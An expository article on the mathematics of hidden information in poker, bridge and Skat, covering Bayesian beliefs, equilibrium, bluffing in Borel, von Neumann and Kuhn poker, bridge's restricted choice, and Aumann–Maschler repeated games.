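# Hiding your own cards while inferring your opponents': algorithms and theory from poker, bridge and Skat

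## Hidden cards, beliefs and equilibrium

Poker, bridge and Skat are games of imperfect information, in which each player sees only some of the cards. Unlike a chess player, who sees the whole position, a card player has to estimate where the missing cards are. Often the best evidence is what the other players have done, such as the bids and bets they made or the cards they chose to play. They draw inferences from that player's actions in the same way. Mathematicians took up the problem in the 1920s, and later programs mostly take one of two approaches. Some deal the unseen cards at random many times and solve each deal as if all the hands were visible. Others compute a strategy that works even against an opponent who knows it.

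### The three games

Poker is a family of betting games, and much of the research concerns one of them, Texas hold'em. Each player receives two private cards. The dealer then turns up five community cards, first three together (the flop), then a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with a round of betting before the flop and after each stage. A player facing a bet can match it, raise it or fold, which means abandoning the hand and any chips already staked. If everyone else folds, the last player takes the pot without showing any cards. Otherwise the remaining players reveal their cards at the showdown, and the best five-card hand wins. Nobody has a partner, and the private cards stay hidden throughout the betting and often permanently.

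Bridge has four players in two fixed partnerships, and each player holds thirteen of the 52 cards. In the opening auction, each bid names a number of tricks and either a trump suit or no trumps. The side that makes the last bid must take at least that many tricks. In a trick, each player plays one card, following the suit of the first card if possible, and the highest card of that suit wins unless someone has played a trump. One member of the side that won the auction, the declarer, plays both of its hands. Under the law of the game that PZBS, the Polish bridge federation, publishes, the declarer's partner (the dummy) lays their hand face up as soon as a defender has led the first card. The other players reveal their cards as they play them, one per trick. During the auction, partners cannot see each other's cards and may inform each other only through their bids, and the opponents have a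 right to ask what those bids mean.

Skat, the national card game of Germany, has three players and a pack of 32 cards. Each player receives ten cards, and the last two lie face down as the "skat". An auction decides who will play alone against the other two. Rulebooks call this player the declarer, but researchers often say "soloist", which avoids confusion with bridge. According to Pagat's *Skat*, a guide to the rules, the soloist may add the skat to the hand without showing it and then discard any two cards face down. The discards count towards the soloist's total, which must reach 61 of the 120 card points in the pack. The soloist can therefore discard a ten to secure its points, or discard the only two cards of a weak suit, and the defenders have to guess what was discarded as well as how the cards were dealt. The soloist can also leave the skat face down, which ISPA Canada's *International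 Skat Order* (2018) calls a Hand game. In a Hand game, no player sees those two cards until play is over. The defenders are allies for one deal only. Each player keeps a separate score, and the next auction may make them opponents.

### Worlds and beliefs

In a simple example, two players each take one card from a pack of three, a jack, a queen and a king, and the third card stays hidden. A *world* is a complete assignment of the unseen cards that fits everything a player has observed. The player with the queen has two possible worlds, one where the opponent has the jack and one where the opponent has the king. Game states that a player cannot tell apart form an *information set*, and the player must use the same probabilities for each action at every state in the set (Ganzfried, 2026, *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information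 Games*). The player with the queen therefore cannot choose to call a bet if the opponent has the jack but fold if the opponent has the king.

A *belief* is a probability distribution over the worlds in an information set. Before anyone acts, the holder of the queen should believe in the jack and the king equally. Suppose the opponent now bets. Bayes' rule gives the new belief in a world w after an action a:

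P(w | a) = [P(w) × σ(a | w)] / Σ [P(w′) × σ(a | w′)]

P(w) is the belief before the action, σ(a | w) is the probability that the opponent takes action a in world w, and the sum runs over every world w′ in the information set. The deal determines P(w), but σ(a | w) depends on the opponent's strategy, which the player cannot observe.

The correct belief after a bet depends on the opponent's strategy, even when the cards and the bet are the same. Suppose three opponents always bet the king but differ in how often they bet the jack. The first never bets the jack, so a bet means the king for certain. The second bets the jack one time in three, so the probability of the king after a bet is 1/(1 + 1/3), or three quarters. The third always bets the jack, so the probability stays at one half. The second opponent is using a *mixed strategy*, which chooses between actions at random with fixed probabilities.

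The same arithmetic applies from the bettor's side, because a player's strategy determines how much an observer can learn from each action. The first opponent reveals the king with every bet. The third hides which of the two cards it holds, but has to risk chips on the worst card in the pack every time it is dealt that card. Bluffing, or betting a weak hand as though it were strong, lies somewhere between the two.

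A *range* is the probability of each hand a player might hold, given that player's strategy and public actions. If the second opponent never bets the queen, the range after a bet is three quarters king and one quarter jack, which anyone who knows the strategy can calculate. An observer's beliefs also depend on the observer's own card, so a player holding the king knows that this bettor has the jack.

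Real games involve many actions in a row. *Policy Based Inference in Trick-Taking Card Games* (Rebstock, Solinas and colleagues, 2019) therefore writes the probability of reaching a state as the product of the probabilities of all the moves that led to it. The chances in the deal are known, and players can count their own moves as certain because they know their own strategy. The probabilities of the other players' moves are harder to determine. The rules alone support some conclusions, such as that a Skat player who fails to follow suit has no card of that suit. Every other inference depends on an assumed model of how the others play, and Rebstock and colleagues accept that this can lead to poor play if the model is wrong or a clever opponent plays deceptively.

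### How much stays hidden, and for how long

Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible two-card holdings, and bridge has about 6.35 × 10^11 possible thirteen-card hands. For Skat, *Imperfect-Information Games on Quantum Computers* (Armbrüster, Edelkamp and colleagues, 2026) gives 42,678,636, the number of ways to split the 22 cards a player cannot see among the two other hands and the skat. The Skat figure is not directly comparable with the other two because it counts worlds rather than single hands. The table counts worlds throughout.

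| Player and moment | What the player cannot see | Worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold'em with two players, after the deal | The opponent's two cards | 1,225 |
| Hold'em with two players, after the river | The opponent's two cards | 990 |
| Skat, any player after the deal | Two hands and the skat | 42,678,636 |
| Skat, soloist after discarding | How 20 cards split between the defenders | 184,756 |
| Bridge, any player during the auction | Three hands | about 8.4 × 10^16 |
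| Bridge, opening leader once dummy is face up | How 26 cards split between two hands | 10,400,600 |

A Skat defender has more possibilities to consider than the table suggests. Before the first trick, the hidden cards again have 42,678,636 possible layouts. But the soloist chose the discards from twelve cards, and any two of those twelve may have been the original skat. Each layout therefore has 66 possible histories, which gives about 2.8 billion states, the maximum that Rebstock and colleagues report. The histories matter when interpreting the auction, because the soloist bid on the original ten cards and may since have discarded some of them.

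Play in trick-taking games reveals hidden cards quickly. When a bridge defender leads the first card, the number of worlds for the declarer falls to 5,200,300, half of what it would be without that card. Every later trick reveals more cards, and a player who shows out of a suit can eliminate many worlds at once. *Improving Search with Supervised Learning in Trick-Based Card Games* (2019) adds that the player's choice of card is also evidence, beyond the card's identity. In poker, betting reveals no cards. The five community cards reduce the opponent's possible hands from 1,225 to 990, and everything else a player learns before the showdown comes from interpreting bets. But a poker program can keep a probability for each of the 1,225 hands, while a bridge program in the auction faces too many worlds to do this and has to sample.

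### What equilibrium guarantees

Bayes' rule requires the opponent's strategy, which a player seldom knows. A player can instead look for a strategy that is safe whatever the opponent does. In one simple game, a player lays a red or black card face down and the other guesses its colour. The guesser wins a point from the hider if right and loses one if wrong. If both players choose each colour with equal probability, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A set of strategies with this property is called a *Nash equilibrium*.

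The card game has two players and is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. For such games the minimax theorem establishes a number v, the value of the game, with

v = max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y)

where x and y are the two players' mixed strategies and u is the first player's expected score. The first player can therefore secure at least v on average even if the opponent knows x in advance, and the opponent can hold the first player to v. In the colour game v is zero. In two-player poker one seat may have an advantage, but players who take turns in the two seats even it out, so an equilibrium player cannot lose on average, leaving aside any fee to the house.

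*Exploitability* measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee. It is v minus the strategy's score against the opponent best suited to beat it. A hider who chooses red 60 per cent of the time loses an average of 0.2 points a round to someone who always guesses red, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.2. A safe strategy can also miss chances to win more. The half-and-half hider only breaks even on average against a guesser who says "red" every time, while a hider who noticed the habit could win a point a round by always choosing black.

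Finding the strongest opponent against a strategy requires searching the whole game, so researchers favor small games. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on adapting to particular opponents, uses Leduc hold'em, a two-player poker game with six cards and 936 information sets. Leduc is small enough for a program to compute exact best responses, and a million iterations of an iterative method brought exploitability below 10^-6.

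With three players, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose three people each lay down a red or a black card. If all three cards match, nobody scores; otherwise the player with the odd card loses two points and the others gain one each. Choosing colours at random is an equilibrium, with an average score of zero. But if two of the players both switch to red, the third, still choosing at random, has the odd card half the time and loses a point a round on average. This can happen in an equilibrium because the definition considers only changes by one player, and neither of the two would have gained by switching alone.

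In the same game, "everyone plays red" and "everyone plays black" are both equilibria, yet a player who plays black while everyone else plays red loses two points every round. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) explains that all equilibria of such a game have the same value, and that if the players choose their strategies from different equilibria, those strategies still form an equilibrium.

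Equilibria are also harder to compute with more than two players. Ganzfried notes that an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the game, while the problem with more players is PPAD-hard. Nobody knows an efficient general method for PPAD-hard problems, and most theorists doubt that one exists. One exact solver needed 1.1 seconds for a three-player poker game with a four-card pack, one card each and a single round of betting. With a five-card pack it had not finished after eight hours, although each player then has only 20 information sets. Ganzfried's approximate method reduced exploitability to 0.0016 in the five-card game, but with three players this means only that no player could gain more than 0.0016 by changing strategy alone.

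Partnerships raise a different problem, which *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with a small signalling game. In card terms, one partner sees the colour of a hidden card and announces a colour, truthfully or not. The other partner and an opponent hear the announcement, and both guess the colour. The partners win a point if the partner is right and the opponent wrong, and lose a point otherwise. If the announcement and both guesses are random, the partners average −1/2 and nobody can do better by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. If one partner instead told the truth and the other believed it, their average would rise to zero. But if the opponent then started believing it too, the partners would lose every time.

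The partners can keep the zero by secretly tossing a coin before the game. The announcement is true on heads and false on tails, and only the partners know which. Bridge players may not do this, because their opponents are entitled to know what a bid means. Carminati and colleagues offer a general remedy, which treats each team as a single player who chooses for both partners but, when acting for one, forgets what only the other has seen. The game then has two players again, which restores the minimax guarantee, provided partners can agree on shared random choices beforehand.

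However, computing the solution is NP-hard. The size of Carminati and colleagues' representation grows at worst in proportion to |H|(b + 1)^(k+1), where |H| is the number of positions in the game, b is the largest number of actions at any point, and k measures how much the partners' private knowledge differs. In bridge, where each partner starts with thirteen cards the other cannot see, the representation would be far too large to compute. Skat falls between the cases because three players bid separately in the auction, and then two sides play out the cards.

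## Why hiding a hand takes randomness, 1921–1958

A poker player who bets only strong hands lets the opponents know when to fold, and bluffing prevents this. By 1950, Émile Borel and John von Neumann had solved simple models of poker in which the right amount of bluffing follows from the sizes of the bet and the pot. Many people have nonetheless thought of bluffing as a matter of psychology, and in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) the Princeton mathematician Harold Kuhn mentioned the common view that this put poker beyond the reach of mathematics. Bridge players used arithmetic similar to the bluffing calculations to work out what a defender reveals by choosing between two equal cards.

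The first solution that used random play, or mixed strategies, dates from 1713 and concerns the card game Le Her, according to Fillion's *The surprisingly old origins of modern decision and game theory*. Pierre Rémond de Montmort printed it in a book on games of chance and credited it to a colleague named Waldegrave. Borel returned to the idea in 1921 and solved games with only a few strategies. HET Website's *Émile Borel, 1871-1956* lists three papers by him on games from 1921 to 1927. Von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928. Borel's poker model appeared in a 1938 book, and von Neumann's in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which he wrote with the economist Oskar Morgenstern.

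### Borel's and von Neumann's models

In Borel's model, *la relance* ("the raise"), two players each put one unit into the pot and receive a random number between 0 and 1 as their hand. The first player either folds or bets an amount B. The second player then folds or calls, and after a call the higher number wins. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models* (2003), solve the game by what they call the principle of indifference. Each player chooses a strategy against which an opponent with a borderline hand does equally well with either action.

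Suppose the second player calls with every hand above some number c. A first player who bets a weak hand wins the two units in the pot with probability c and loses B with probability 1 − c. Betting and folding are equally good when

2c = B(1 − c), which gives c = B/(B + 2).

If the bet equals the pot, so that B is 2, the second player should call with the better half of all hands. The first player should bet every hand above c and a fraction 2/(B + 2), or one half, of the hands below it. One bet in three is then a bluff, so a second player with a borderline hand breaks even by paying 2 units to call for the 4 already in the pot. The first player loses a quarter of a unit per deal on average, because he or she forfeits the pot whenever he or she does not bet.

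Von Neumann changed that rule so that a first player who does not want to bet can *check*, and the two players then compare hands for the antes. This gives the first player an advantage of B/((B + 1)(B + 4)) per deal. The advantage is largest, at 1/9 of a unit, when the bet equals the pot. A bet half or twice that size gains 1/10.

With the pot-sized bet, the first player bets the top two ninths of hands and the bottom ninth, and checks everything in between. The second player calls with the top four ninths. There are again two genuine bets for each bluff, so a borderline caller breaks even. The calling rate makes bluffing and checking equally good for a hand of exactly 1/9, the strongest bluffing hand. If the player checks it, it wins the pot of 2 one time in nine, for an average of 2/9. If the player bets it, the opponent folds five times in nine and calls four times in nine, for an average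 of (5/9 × 2) − (4/9 × 2), also 2/9. The weakest genuine bet, at 7/9, beats half of the hands that call.

When a player can check instead of betting, it is better to bluff with the worst hands than with moderate ones. A bluff almost always loses if the opponent calls, so the strength of the hand matters little, but after a check a moderate hand may well beat the opponent's. In Borel's model, where checking is impossible, a player can bluff with any of the weak hands and do equally well against correct play. Ferguson and Ferguson recommend the best of these hands, since they gain the most from an opponent who calls too often.

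Neither model requires a player to toss a coin. The first player can follow a fixed rule for each hand, and the deal supplies the randomness because the opponent cannot see the hand. With only a few possible hands, a fixed rule no longer works. A player who holds the jack in one deal out of three can bluff with it in one deal out of nine only by betting it a third of the time and checking it otherwise.

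### Kuhn's three-card poker

Kuhn's game uses the three-card deal from the earlier examples, and each player antes one unit. The first player can check or bet one unit. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a check, the second player can check or bet. If the second player checks, there is a showdown for the antes. If the second player bets, the first player must call or fold.

Kuhn counted 27 deterministic strategies for the first player and 64 for the second, but most are plainly poor. Nobody should fold the king or call with the jack. The first player should not open by betting with the queen, because an opponent with the jack will fold and one with the king will call. Checking gives the opponent a chance to bluff with the jack. The table shows how the players make the remaining choices in equilibrium, where a can be any number from 0 to 1/3.

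| Card | First player's opening | First player's reply to a bet after checking | Second player after a check | Second player's reply to a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | bets with probability a | folds | bets with probability 1/3 | folds |
| Queen | checks | calls with probability a + 1/3 | checks | calls with probability 1/3 |
| King | bets with probability 3a | calls | bets | calls |

The king's row has a factor of three because it makes a second player who holds the queen and faces a bet indifferent between folding and calling. The jack and king were equally likely before the bet, so the odds of jack to king are now a to 3a, or 1 to 3. Folding loses the ante, for a result of −1. Calling wins 2 a quarter of the time and loses 2 three quarters of the time, which also averages −1. For the same number of king bets, the second player could gain by always folding the queen if the first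 player bluffed less, or by always calling with it if the first player bluffed more.

The second player has to call with a queen at a rate that makes checking and betting a jack equally good for the first player. Checking the jack always loses 1. Betting it wins 1 if the second player holds the queen and folds, and loses 2 otherwise. If the second player calls with a queen one third of the time, the bluff succeeds one third of the time, because the second player holds the queen in half of the deals and folds it in two thirds of those. Betting the jack therefore also averages 1/3 − 4/3 = −1.

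After a check, the second player bets every king and one jack in three, so a first player holding the queen faces the same odds of 1 to 3. The first player must call with the queen often enough to stop the second player from bluffing with every jack. The required rate, a + 1/3, rises with a because a first player who bets more kings checks fewer of them. The second player's bluff is then more likely to face a queen, which the first player might fold.

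The value of the game is the mean of the first player's average results with each card. The first player loses an average of 1 with the jack. With the queen, folding to every bet loses 1 to the king and gains an average of 1/3 against the jack, for an average of −1/3. Betting with the king wins 1 from the jack and an average of 4/3 from the queen, for an average of 7/6. The mean of the three results is −1/18, so the first player loses one eighteenth of an ante per hand on average. Kuhn thought it plausible that this disadvantage comes from having to act first.

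Suppose the first player bets every king but never bluffs with the jack. An alert opponent then knows that a bet means a king and folds every queen. The first player wins only 1 with the king, instead of an average of 7/6. Since the first player holds the king in a third of all deals, the extra loss is 1/3 × 1/6, or 1/18 per hand. This doubles the total loss to 1/9, even if the first player calls with the queen at the best rate, two thirds of the time. Bluffing with one jack in six, half the correct rate, would halve the extra loss to 1/36.

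Never bluffing increases the first player's losses, however, only if the second player notices and changes strategy to exploit it. Against a second player who keeps to the equilibrium strategy and calls with a queen one time in three, a first player who never bluffs still loses only 1/18 per hand.

The first player can also avoid bluffing altogether by never opening with a bet. This is the equilibrium with a = 0, in which the first player checks with all three cards, so the check reveals nothing about the hand. Checking with the king, which Kuhn called "underbidding", loses nothing here, because the first player can call when the second player bluffs and earns the same 7/6 as by betting. The first player needs to bluff only in proportion to how often they bet with the king.

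Kuhn also showed that the solution changes with the size of the bet, written here as b times the ante. If b is less than 1, the first player always bets the king and bluffs with the jack with probability b/(2 + b), which is one fifth for a bet of half the ante. If b is between 1 and 2, the first player never bluffs and always checks the king, while the second player still bluffs with probability b/(2 + b). At b = 2 the game is even, and the first player can secure that result without ever bluffing or calling with the queen.

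### Restricted choice in bridge

A bridge defender often holds two cards of equal value, such as the queen and jack of a suit. Either card can take the same tricks, but the choice of which to play may help declarer locate the other. The bridge writer Richard Pavlicek gives the example of a dummy with A-10-7-6-5 opposite declarer's K-4-3-2. The defenders hold the queen, the jack and two small cards. Declarer plays the king, West follows with a small card and East drops the queen. When declarer leads the suit again, West plays the other small card.

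Only the jack is still missing. If East began with the queen alone, West has the jack, and declarer should finesse by playing dummy's ten. If East began with the queen and jack, declarer should play the ace, and the jack will fall. Before play starts, the probability that East holds the queen alone is 6.22 per cent, and the probability that East holds the queen and jack is 6.78 per cent, a ratio of exactly 11 to 12. Those figures seem to favour the ace slightly.

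But an East with both honours might have played the jack. Let q be the probability that East plays the queen from queen-jack. Bayes' rule then gives

P(queen alone | East plays the queen) = 6.22 / (6.22 + 6.78q)

If East chooses at random, with q = 1/2, the finesse works with probability 64.7 per cent, almost twice that of playing the ace. If East always plays the queen, with q = 1, the finesse works with probability 47.8 per cent and the ace becomes the better play. Bridge players call this reasoning the principle of restricted choice, because a defender with a single honour had no choice about which honour to play. The Spectator (1999) compares it to the puzzle of a car behind one of three doors, where the person who opens an empty door may have had two to choose from or only one.

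Pavlicek tests the principle by changing one card. With A-J-10-7-6 opposite 5-4-3-2, the missing king and queen are equal. If a finesse of the jack loses to either of them and West has followed twice with small cards, declarer should finesse again. With A-Q-10-7-6 opposite 5-4-3-2, the king and jack are missing. East would always take the queen with the king, with or without the jack, so seeing the king gives declarer no evidence about the jack. The initial odds of 6.8 to 6.2 still apply, and declarer should play the ace on the second round.

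Declarer can also ignore which honour appears. Nune's *Restricted Choise* credits Borel with the idea of imagining both honours painted green, so that nobody can tell them apart. In Pavlicek's example, East holds one green card alone in 12.43 per cent of all deals and both green cards in 6.78 per cent. A declarer who always finesses wins in the first group and loses in the second, and is guaranteed this result whatever q East chooses.

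East can hold declarer to that result with a wide range of values of q. After the queen, the finesse is better if 6.78q is below 6.22, which means q below 11/12, or about 0.917. By the same calculation, the finesse is better after the jack if q is above 1/12, or about 0.083. Between these limits, declarer should finesse no matter which honour falls.

| Probability q of playing the queen from queen-jack | Chance the queen was alone, if it falls | Chance the jack was alone, if it falls | Share of all deals in which the best play wins |
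|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 64.7% | 64.7% | 12.43% |
| 3/4 | 55.0% | 78.6% | 12.43% |
| 11/12 | 50.0% | 91.7% | 12.43% |
| 1 | 47.8% | 100% | 13.00% |

If East always plays the queen from queen-jack, declarer knows when the jack appears that East has no queen, and finesses. When East plays the queen, declarer plays the ace and wins 6.78 per cent of all deals instead of 6.22. East's habit therefore raises declarer's success rate by about 0.56 percentage points over all deals. Always playing the jack would have the same effect.

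A player can hide a holding without perfect secrecy by playing different hands alike often enough that the observer has no reason to respond differently. When q is 3/4, East's card changes declarer's beliefs a good deal, but the finesse is still right in both cases, so the information is useless. Kuhn poker leaves less room for error because the holder of the queen is already indifferent between calling and folding, and any change in the bettor's odds makes one of them better.

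Borel treated a defender's habits as an assumption. In the preface to Borel and Chéron's *The Mathematical Theory of Bridge* (2017), the English edition of their French book, he wrote that readers could dispute his hypotheses about players' psychology, but that the calculations were either correct or false. The equilibrium argument reduces the need for such hypotheses. East does best by varying which honour to play, whatever East's temperament, and a declarer who always finesses does not need to know how East chooses.

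The British player Terence Reese made the principle widely known in *The Expert Game* (1958), published in America as *Master Play* in 1960. Nune says that Alan Truscott had discussed the idea earlier in the *Contract Bridge Journal*, and traces it further back to a 1936 book by Pierre Bellanger and to Borel and Chéron's mathematical analysis of 1940. A review by Greenwood (1941) confirms the date of Borel and Chéron's book, whose second edition (1954) added a chapter on applying Bayes' theorem to play. The claim about Bellanger is less secure, because Nune gives no references for it and dates the English translation of Borel and Chéron to 1954, twenty years too early.

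Reese advised declarers to assume that a defender had no choice of card. *Restricted Revisited* (Mackinnon, 2013) warns against applying this advice without listing the possible holdings. In one example, dummy has A-2 and declarer K-Q-9-8-4-3. West plays the ten under the ace, and East follows low to the first two rounds. The ten could be alone, but a competent West would also play the ten or jack from jack-ten and a small card, since this loses no trick and may deceive declarer. Mackinnon puts the chance of a lone ten at only 29 per cent, so declarer should play the king and queen and expect the jack to fall.

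Defenders must also consider their partners. Mackinnon observed that experts usually play the more informative of two equal cards, probably because they trust their partners to use the information. They may therefore be well outside the range in which declarer learns nothing useful. Pavlicek doubts that declarers can profit, because they cannot know whether a particular opponent has this habit. Declarers who face the same opponents repeatedly, however, have more chances to discover it.

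## How much information to give away, 1966–1982

A poker player who gives away their hand can lose only that pot, because the hand ends after a few bets. In other conflicts the same secret matters over many rounds, and each use of it may help the opponent in all the later ones. Between 1966 and 1968 the mathematicians Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out how much an informed player should reveal in such conflicts. Depending on the payoffs, the best strategy may be to conceal everything, reveal everything or reveal part of the secret through a biased lottery. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson addressed the related problem of what a player should believe after the opponent makes a move they should never make.

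### One secret, many rounds

Aumann and Maschler wrote up their results, some of them with Richard Stearns, in reports to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Oskar Morgenstern and Harold Kuhn had helped bring the group together. The reports were influential but hard to find. Sorin recalls in *Reviews and Comments* that he got three of them from the game theorist Jean-Pierre Ponssard. MIT Press published them in 1995 as *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information, vol 1*.

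In the basic model, chance selects one of several payoff matrices with probabilities that both players know, but only one player learns which matrix it is. They then play that matrix repeatedly. In each round, the informed player chooses a row and the opponent chooses a column at the same time, and the opponent pays the amount in the entry where they meet. Both players see the row and column, but the opponent does not see the payment, which could identify the matrix. Each player cares only about the average payment over a long run of rounds.

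Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, explains the theory through examples with two equally likely matrices, A and B. One of them, here called the prize game, has

A = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and B = [[0, 0], [0, 1]]

where each inner bracket is a row. With only one round to play, the informed player should choose the top row in A and the bottom row in B, which wins 1/2 on average. In a longer game, that first choice reveals the matrix. The opponent can then always choose the column that pays nothing, and the informed player's average falls towards zero.

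The informed player can instead ignore the secret and choose rows in the same way under both matrices. If p is the probability of A, the players are then in effect playing the average matrix pA + (1 − p)B. Its value, u(p), is the most the informed player can guarantee per round without using the information. In the prize game u(p) = p(1 − p), so at p = 1/2 a player who tosses a coin to choose the row wins 1/4 per round, and no strategy does better in the long run. If the players know which round is the last, the informed player can ignore the secret until then and use it in that round, which raises the average over T rounds to at least 1/4 + 1/(4T).

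Reversing the sign of every entry gives a penalty game, in which the informed player should do the opposite and use the information openly. The informed player chooses the bottom row in A and the top row in B, and never loses anything. The opponent can identify the matrix after one round but cannot profit from knowing it. An informed player who concealed the matrix by tossing a coin would lose 1/4 per round on average.

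### Revealing part of the secret

In another of Renault's examples, the opponent has three columns:

A = [[4, 0, 2], [4, 0, −2]] and B = [[0, 4, −2], [0, 4, 2]]

An opponent who knows the matrix loses nothing by choosing the middle column in A and the left column in B. Complete concealment also yields nothing, because at p = 1/2 both rows of the average matrix are [2, 2, 0] and the opponent always chooses the right column.

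But the informed player can earn 1 per round by choosing a row once, by lottery, and playing it for the rest of the game. If the matrix is A, the lottery selects the top row with probability 3/4 and the bottom row with probability 1/4. If the matrix is B, the probabilities are the other way round. After seeing the top row, an opponent who knows about the lottery calculates

P(A | top) = (1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 3/4

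and after seeing the bottom row the same calculation gives 1/4.

When the opponent believes the matrix is A with probability 3/4, every column has an expected loss. The middle column loses nothing in A but 4 in B, for an average loss of 1. The right column loses 2 in A and gains 2 in B, which also averages to a loss of 1, and the left column loses 3 on average. After the bottom row, the opponent is in the mirror-image position, with a belief of 3/4 in B. One time in four, the informed player has to keep playing the row that does worse against the right column in the true matrix. Otherwise, the chosen row would reveal the matrix completely.

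| Game, at p = 1/2 | Conceal everything | Reveal everything | Best long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize game | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Penalty game | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-column game | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### The cav u theorem

Aumann and Maschler found one formula that covers all three cases. A function is concave if its graph never dips below a straight line joining two of its points. The concave hull of u, written cav u, is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. With two matrices, it looks like a string stretched tightly over the graph of u. Their theorem is that the long-run value of the game is cav u(p). In any sufficiently long game, the informed player can secure that average to within an arbitrarily small margin, and the opponent can prevent anything higher.

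In the prize game the graph of u is a dome. The string lies along it, so cav u = u and revealing the matrix gains nothing. In the penalty game the graph sags between two zeros, and the string runs straight across at zero. In the three-column game

u(p) = min(4p, 4(1 − p), |4p − 2|)

which has the shape of a letter M, with peaks of height 1 at p = 1/4 and p = 3/4. The string runs level between the peaks. If p starts at 1/10, however, string and graph coincide, and the informed player may as well conceal everything. The right amount to reveal therefore depends on what the opponent already believes as well as on the payoffs.

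The proof that the informed player can secure cav u(p) rests on what Aumann and Maschler called splitting. If the opponent uses Bayes' rule and knows the informed player's strategy, the possible later beliefs must average out to the original one. The splitting lemma is the converse: the informed player can produce any set of later beliefs whose average is the original belief. To produce the belief p_s with probability λ_s, the informed player sends signal s in state k with probability

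λ_s × p_s(k) / p(k)

where p(k) and p_s(k) are the probabilities of state k before and after the signal. Suppose p is 0.4 in the three-column game. To split it into 1/4 and 3/4, the informed player must produce the higher belief with probability 0.3, because 0.7 × 1/4 + 0.3 × 3/4 = 0.4. The formula then gives the top row a probability of 0.3 × 0.75/0.4, or 56.25 per cent, in A and 0.3 × 0.25/0.6, or 12.5 per cent, in B.

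After the lottery, the informed player ignores the secret and plays the best strategy for the average matrix at the new belief. This secures u(p_s) per round even if the opponent has seen the result. An opponent who has not seen it has fewer strategies and can do no better. The informed player's expected average payoff is therefore at least the sum of λ_s u(p_s). Every point on the string is a weighted average of this kind, so the informed player can secure cav u(p) by choosing the right beliefs.

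The opponent's side of the proof depends on how far a belief can move. The informed player can earn more than u in a round only by choosing rows differently in different states, which shifts the opponent's belief. The extra gain is at most M times the expected shift, where M is the largest payment in any matrix, ignoring signs. Since the belief in each state is a probability with a fixed average, the expected squares of its shifts add up to at most p(k)(1 − p(k)), however long the game lasts. Renault uses this to bound the value v_T(p) of a game with T rounds:

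cav u(p) ≤ v_T(p) ≤ cav u(p) + M × Σ √[p(k)(1 − p(k))] / √T

In the three-column game at p = 1/2, the last term is 4/√T, which falls to 0.04 after 10,000 rounds. After thirteen rounds, the number of tricks in a bridge deal, it is still 1.1, which is more than the long-run value.

In that argument, the opponent calculates beliefs from the informed player's strategy, which a real opponent would not know. Aumann and Maschler therefore also gave the opponent a strategy that needs no beliefs, based on a theorem that David Blackwell had published in 1956. The opponent keeps a running average of what the payments would have been in each state and tries to keep all the averages low at once. In the three-column game at p = 1/2, the target is 1 for both matrices. If the average for A rises above 1, the opponent mixes the middle and right columns equally. The expected payment in A is then at most 1,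 whichever row the informed player chooses. If the average for B is too high, the opponent mixes the left and right columns equally instead. Blackwell's theorem also shows that a player who chooses repeatedly can make average regret approach zero, an idea that later poker algorithms would use.

### A bluff as a lottery

The players above choose at the same time, but a poker player usually sees a bet before responding. In *Zero-sum sequential games with incomplete information* (1973), Ponssard and Zamir proved that if the informed player moves first in each round, the value is exactly cav u for any number of rounds, including one, provided that u is also calculated for a game in which the opponent sees the row before choosing a column.

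*E-Bayesian Solutions of Zero-Sum Games in Extensive Form* (Ponssard, 1974) shows how this works in a single deal of a small card game. One player receives a high or low card with equal probability, and may drop out for no gain or loss, raise by 1 or raise by 2. After a raise, the opponent may call, or fold and lose 1. If the opponent calls a raise of 1, the raiser wins 2 with the high card or loses 1 with the low card. If the opponent calls a raise of 2, the raiser wins 3 with the high card or loses 2 with the low card.

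A player who always raises wins an average of 1/2, because the opponent calls every time. A player who raises only with the high card also averages 1/2, because the opponent always folds. The best strategy is to raise by 2 with every high card and two thirds of low cards. The opponent then gives the high card a probability of zero after a drop and 3/5 after a raise. At 3/5, calling costs the opponent an average of 3/5 × 3 − 2/5 × 2 = 1, the same as folding. The raiser wins an average of 1 from each raise and raises in five deals out of six, so the overall average is 5/6.

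Bluffing in this game, as in Kuhn poker, splits the opponent's belief that the bluffer's card is high. That belief starts at 1/2 and becomes 0 with probability 1/6 or 3/5 with probability 5/6. The bluffer gives up some secrecy by dropping a third of the low cards, but gains because the remaining raises are more convincing.

### Beliefs after an unexpected move

A player following an equilibrium strategy in Ponssard's game never raises by 1, but the opponent still needs a reply to that raise. Bayes' rule can't give the probability that the raiser has a high card, because it divides the probability of both holding a high card and raising by 1 by the total probability of raising by 1, and both are zero.

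The opponent's reply to a raise of 1 matters even though the first player should never make that raise. In equilibrium the opponent calls a raise of 2 one third of the time, so the first player averages 5/3 with the high card and zero with the low one. If the opponent calls a raise of 1 with probability c, that raise earns 1 + c with the high card and 1 − 2c with the low card. Neither holder gains by switching to the smaller raise if c is between 1/2 and 2/3. The opponent therefore has to mix calls and folds, which is rational only if each loses the same amount on average. If h is the probability the opponent assigns to the high card after a raise of 1, this requires 2h − (1 − h) = 1, so h must be 2/3.

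Ponssard found it disturbing that a move nobody should make must still come twice as often from the high card as from the low one. At John Harsanyi's suggestion, he required each size of raise to occur with at least a small probability ε, solved the new game, and then let ε shrink to zero. In the new game, the first player does raise by 1 twice as often with the high card as with the low one. As ε shrinks, the opponent's calling rate approaches 5/9, which is within the range that deters the smaller raise.

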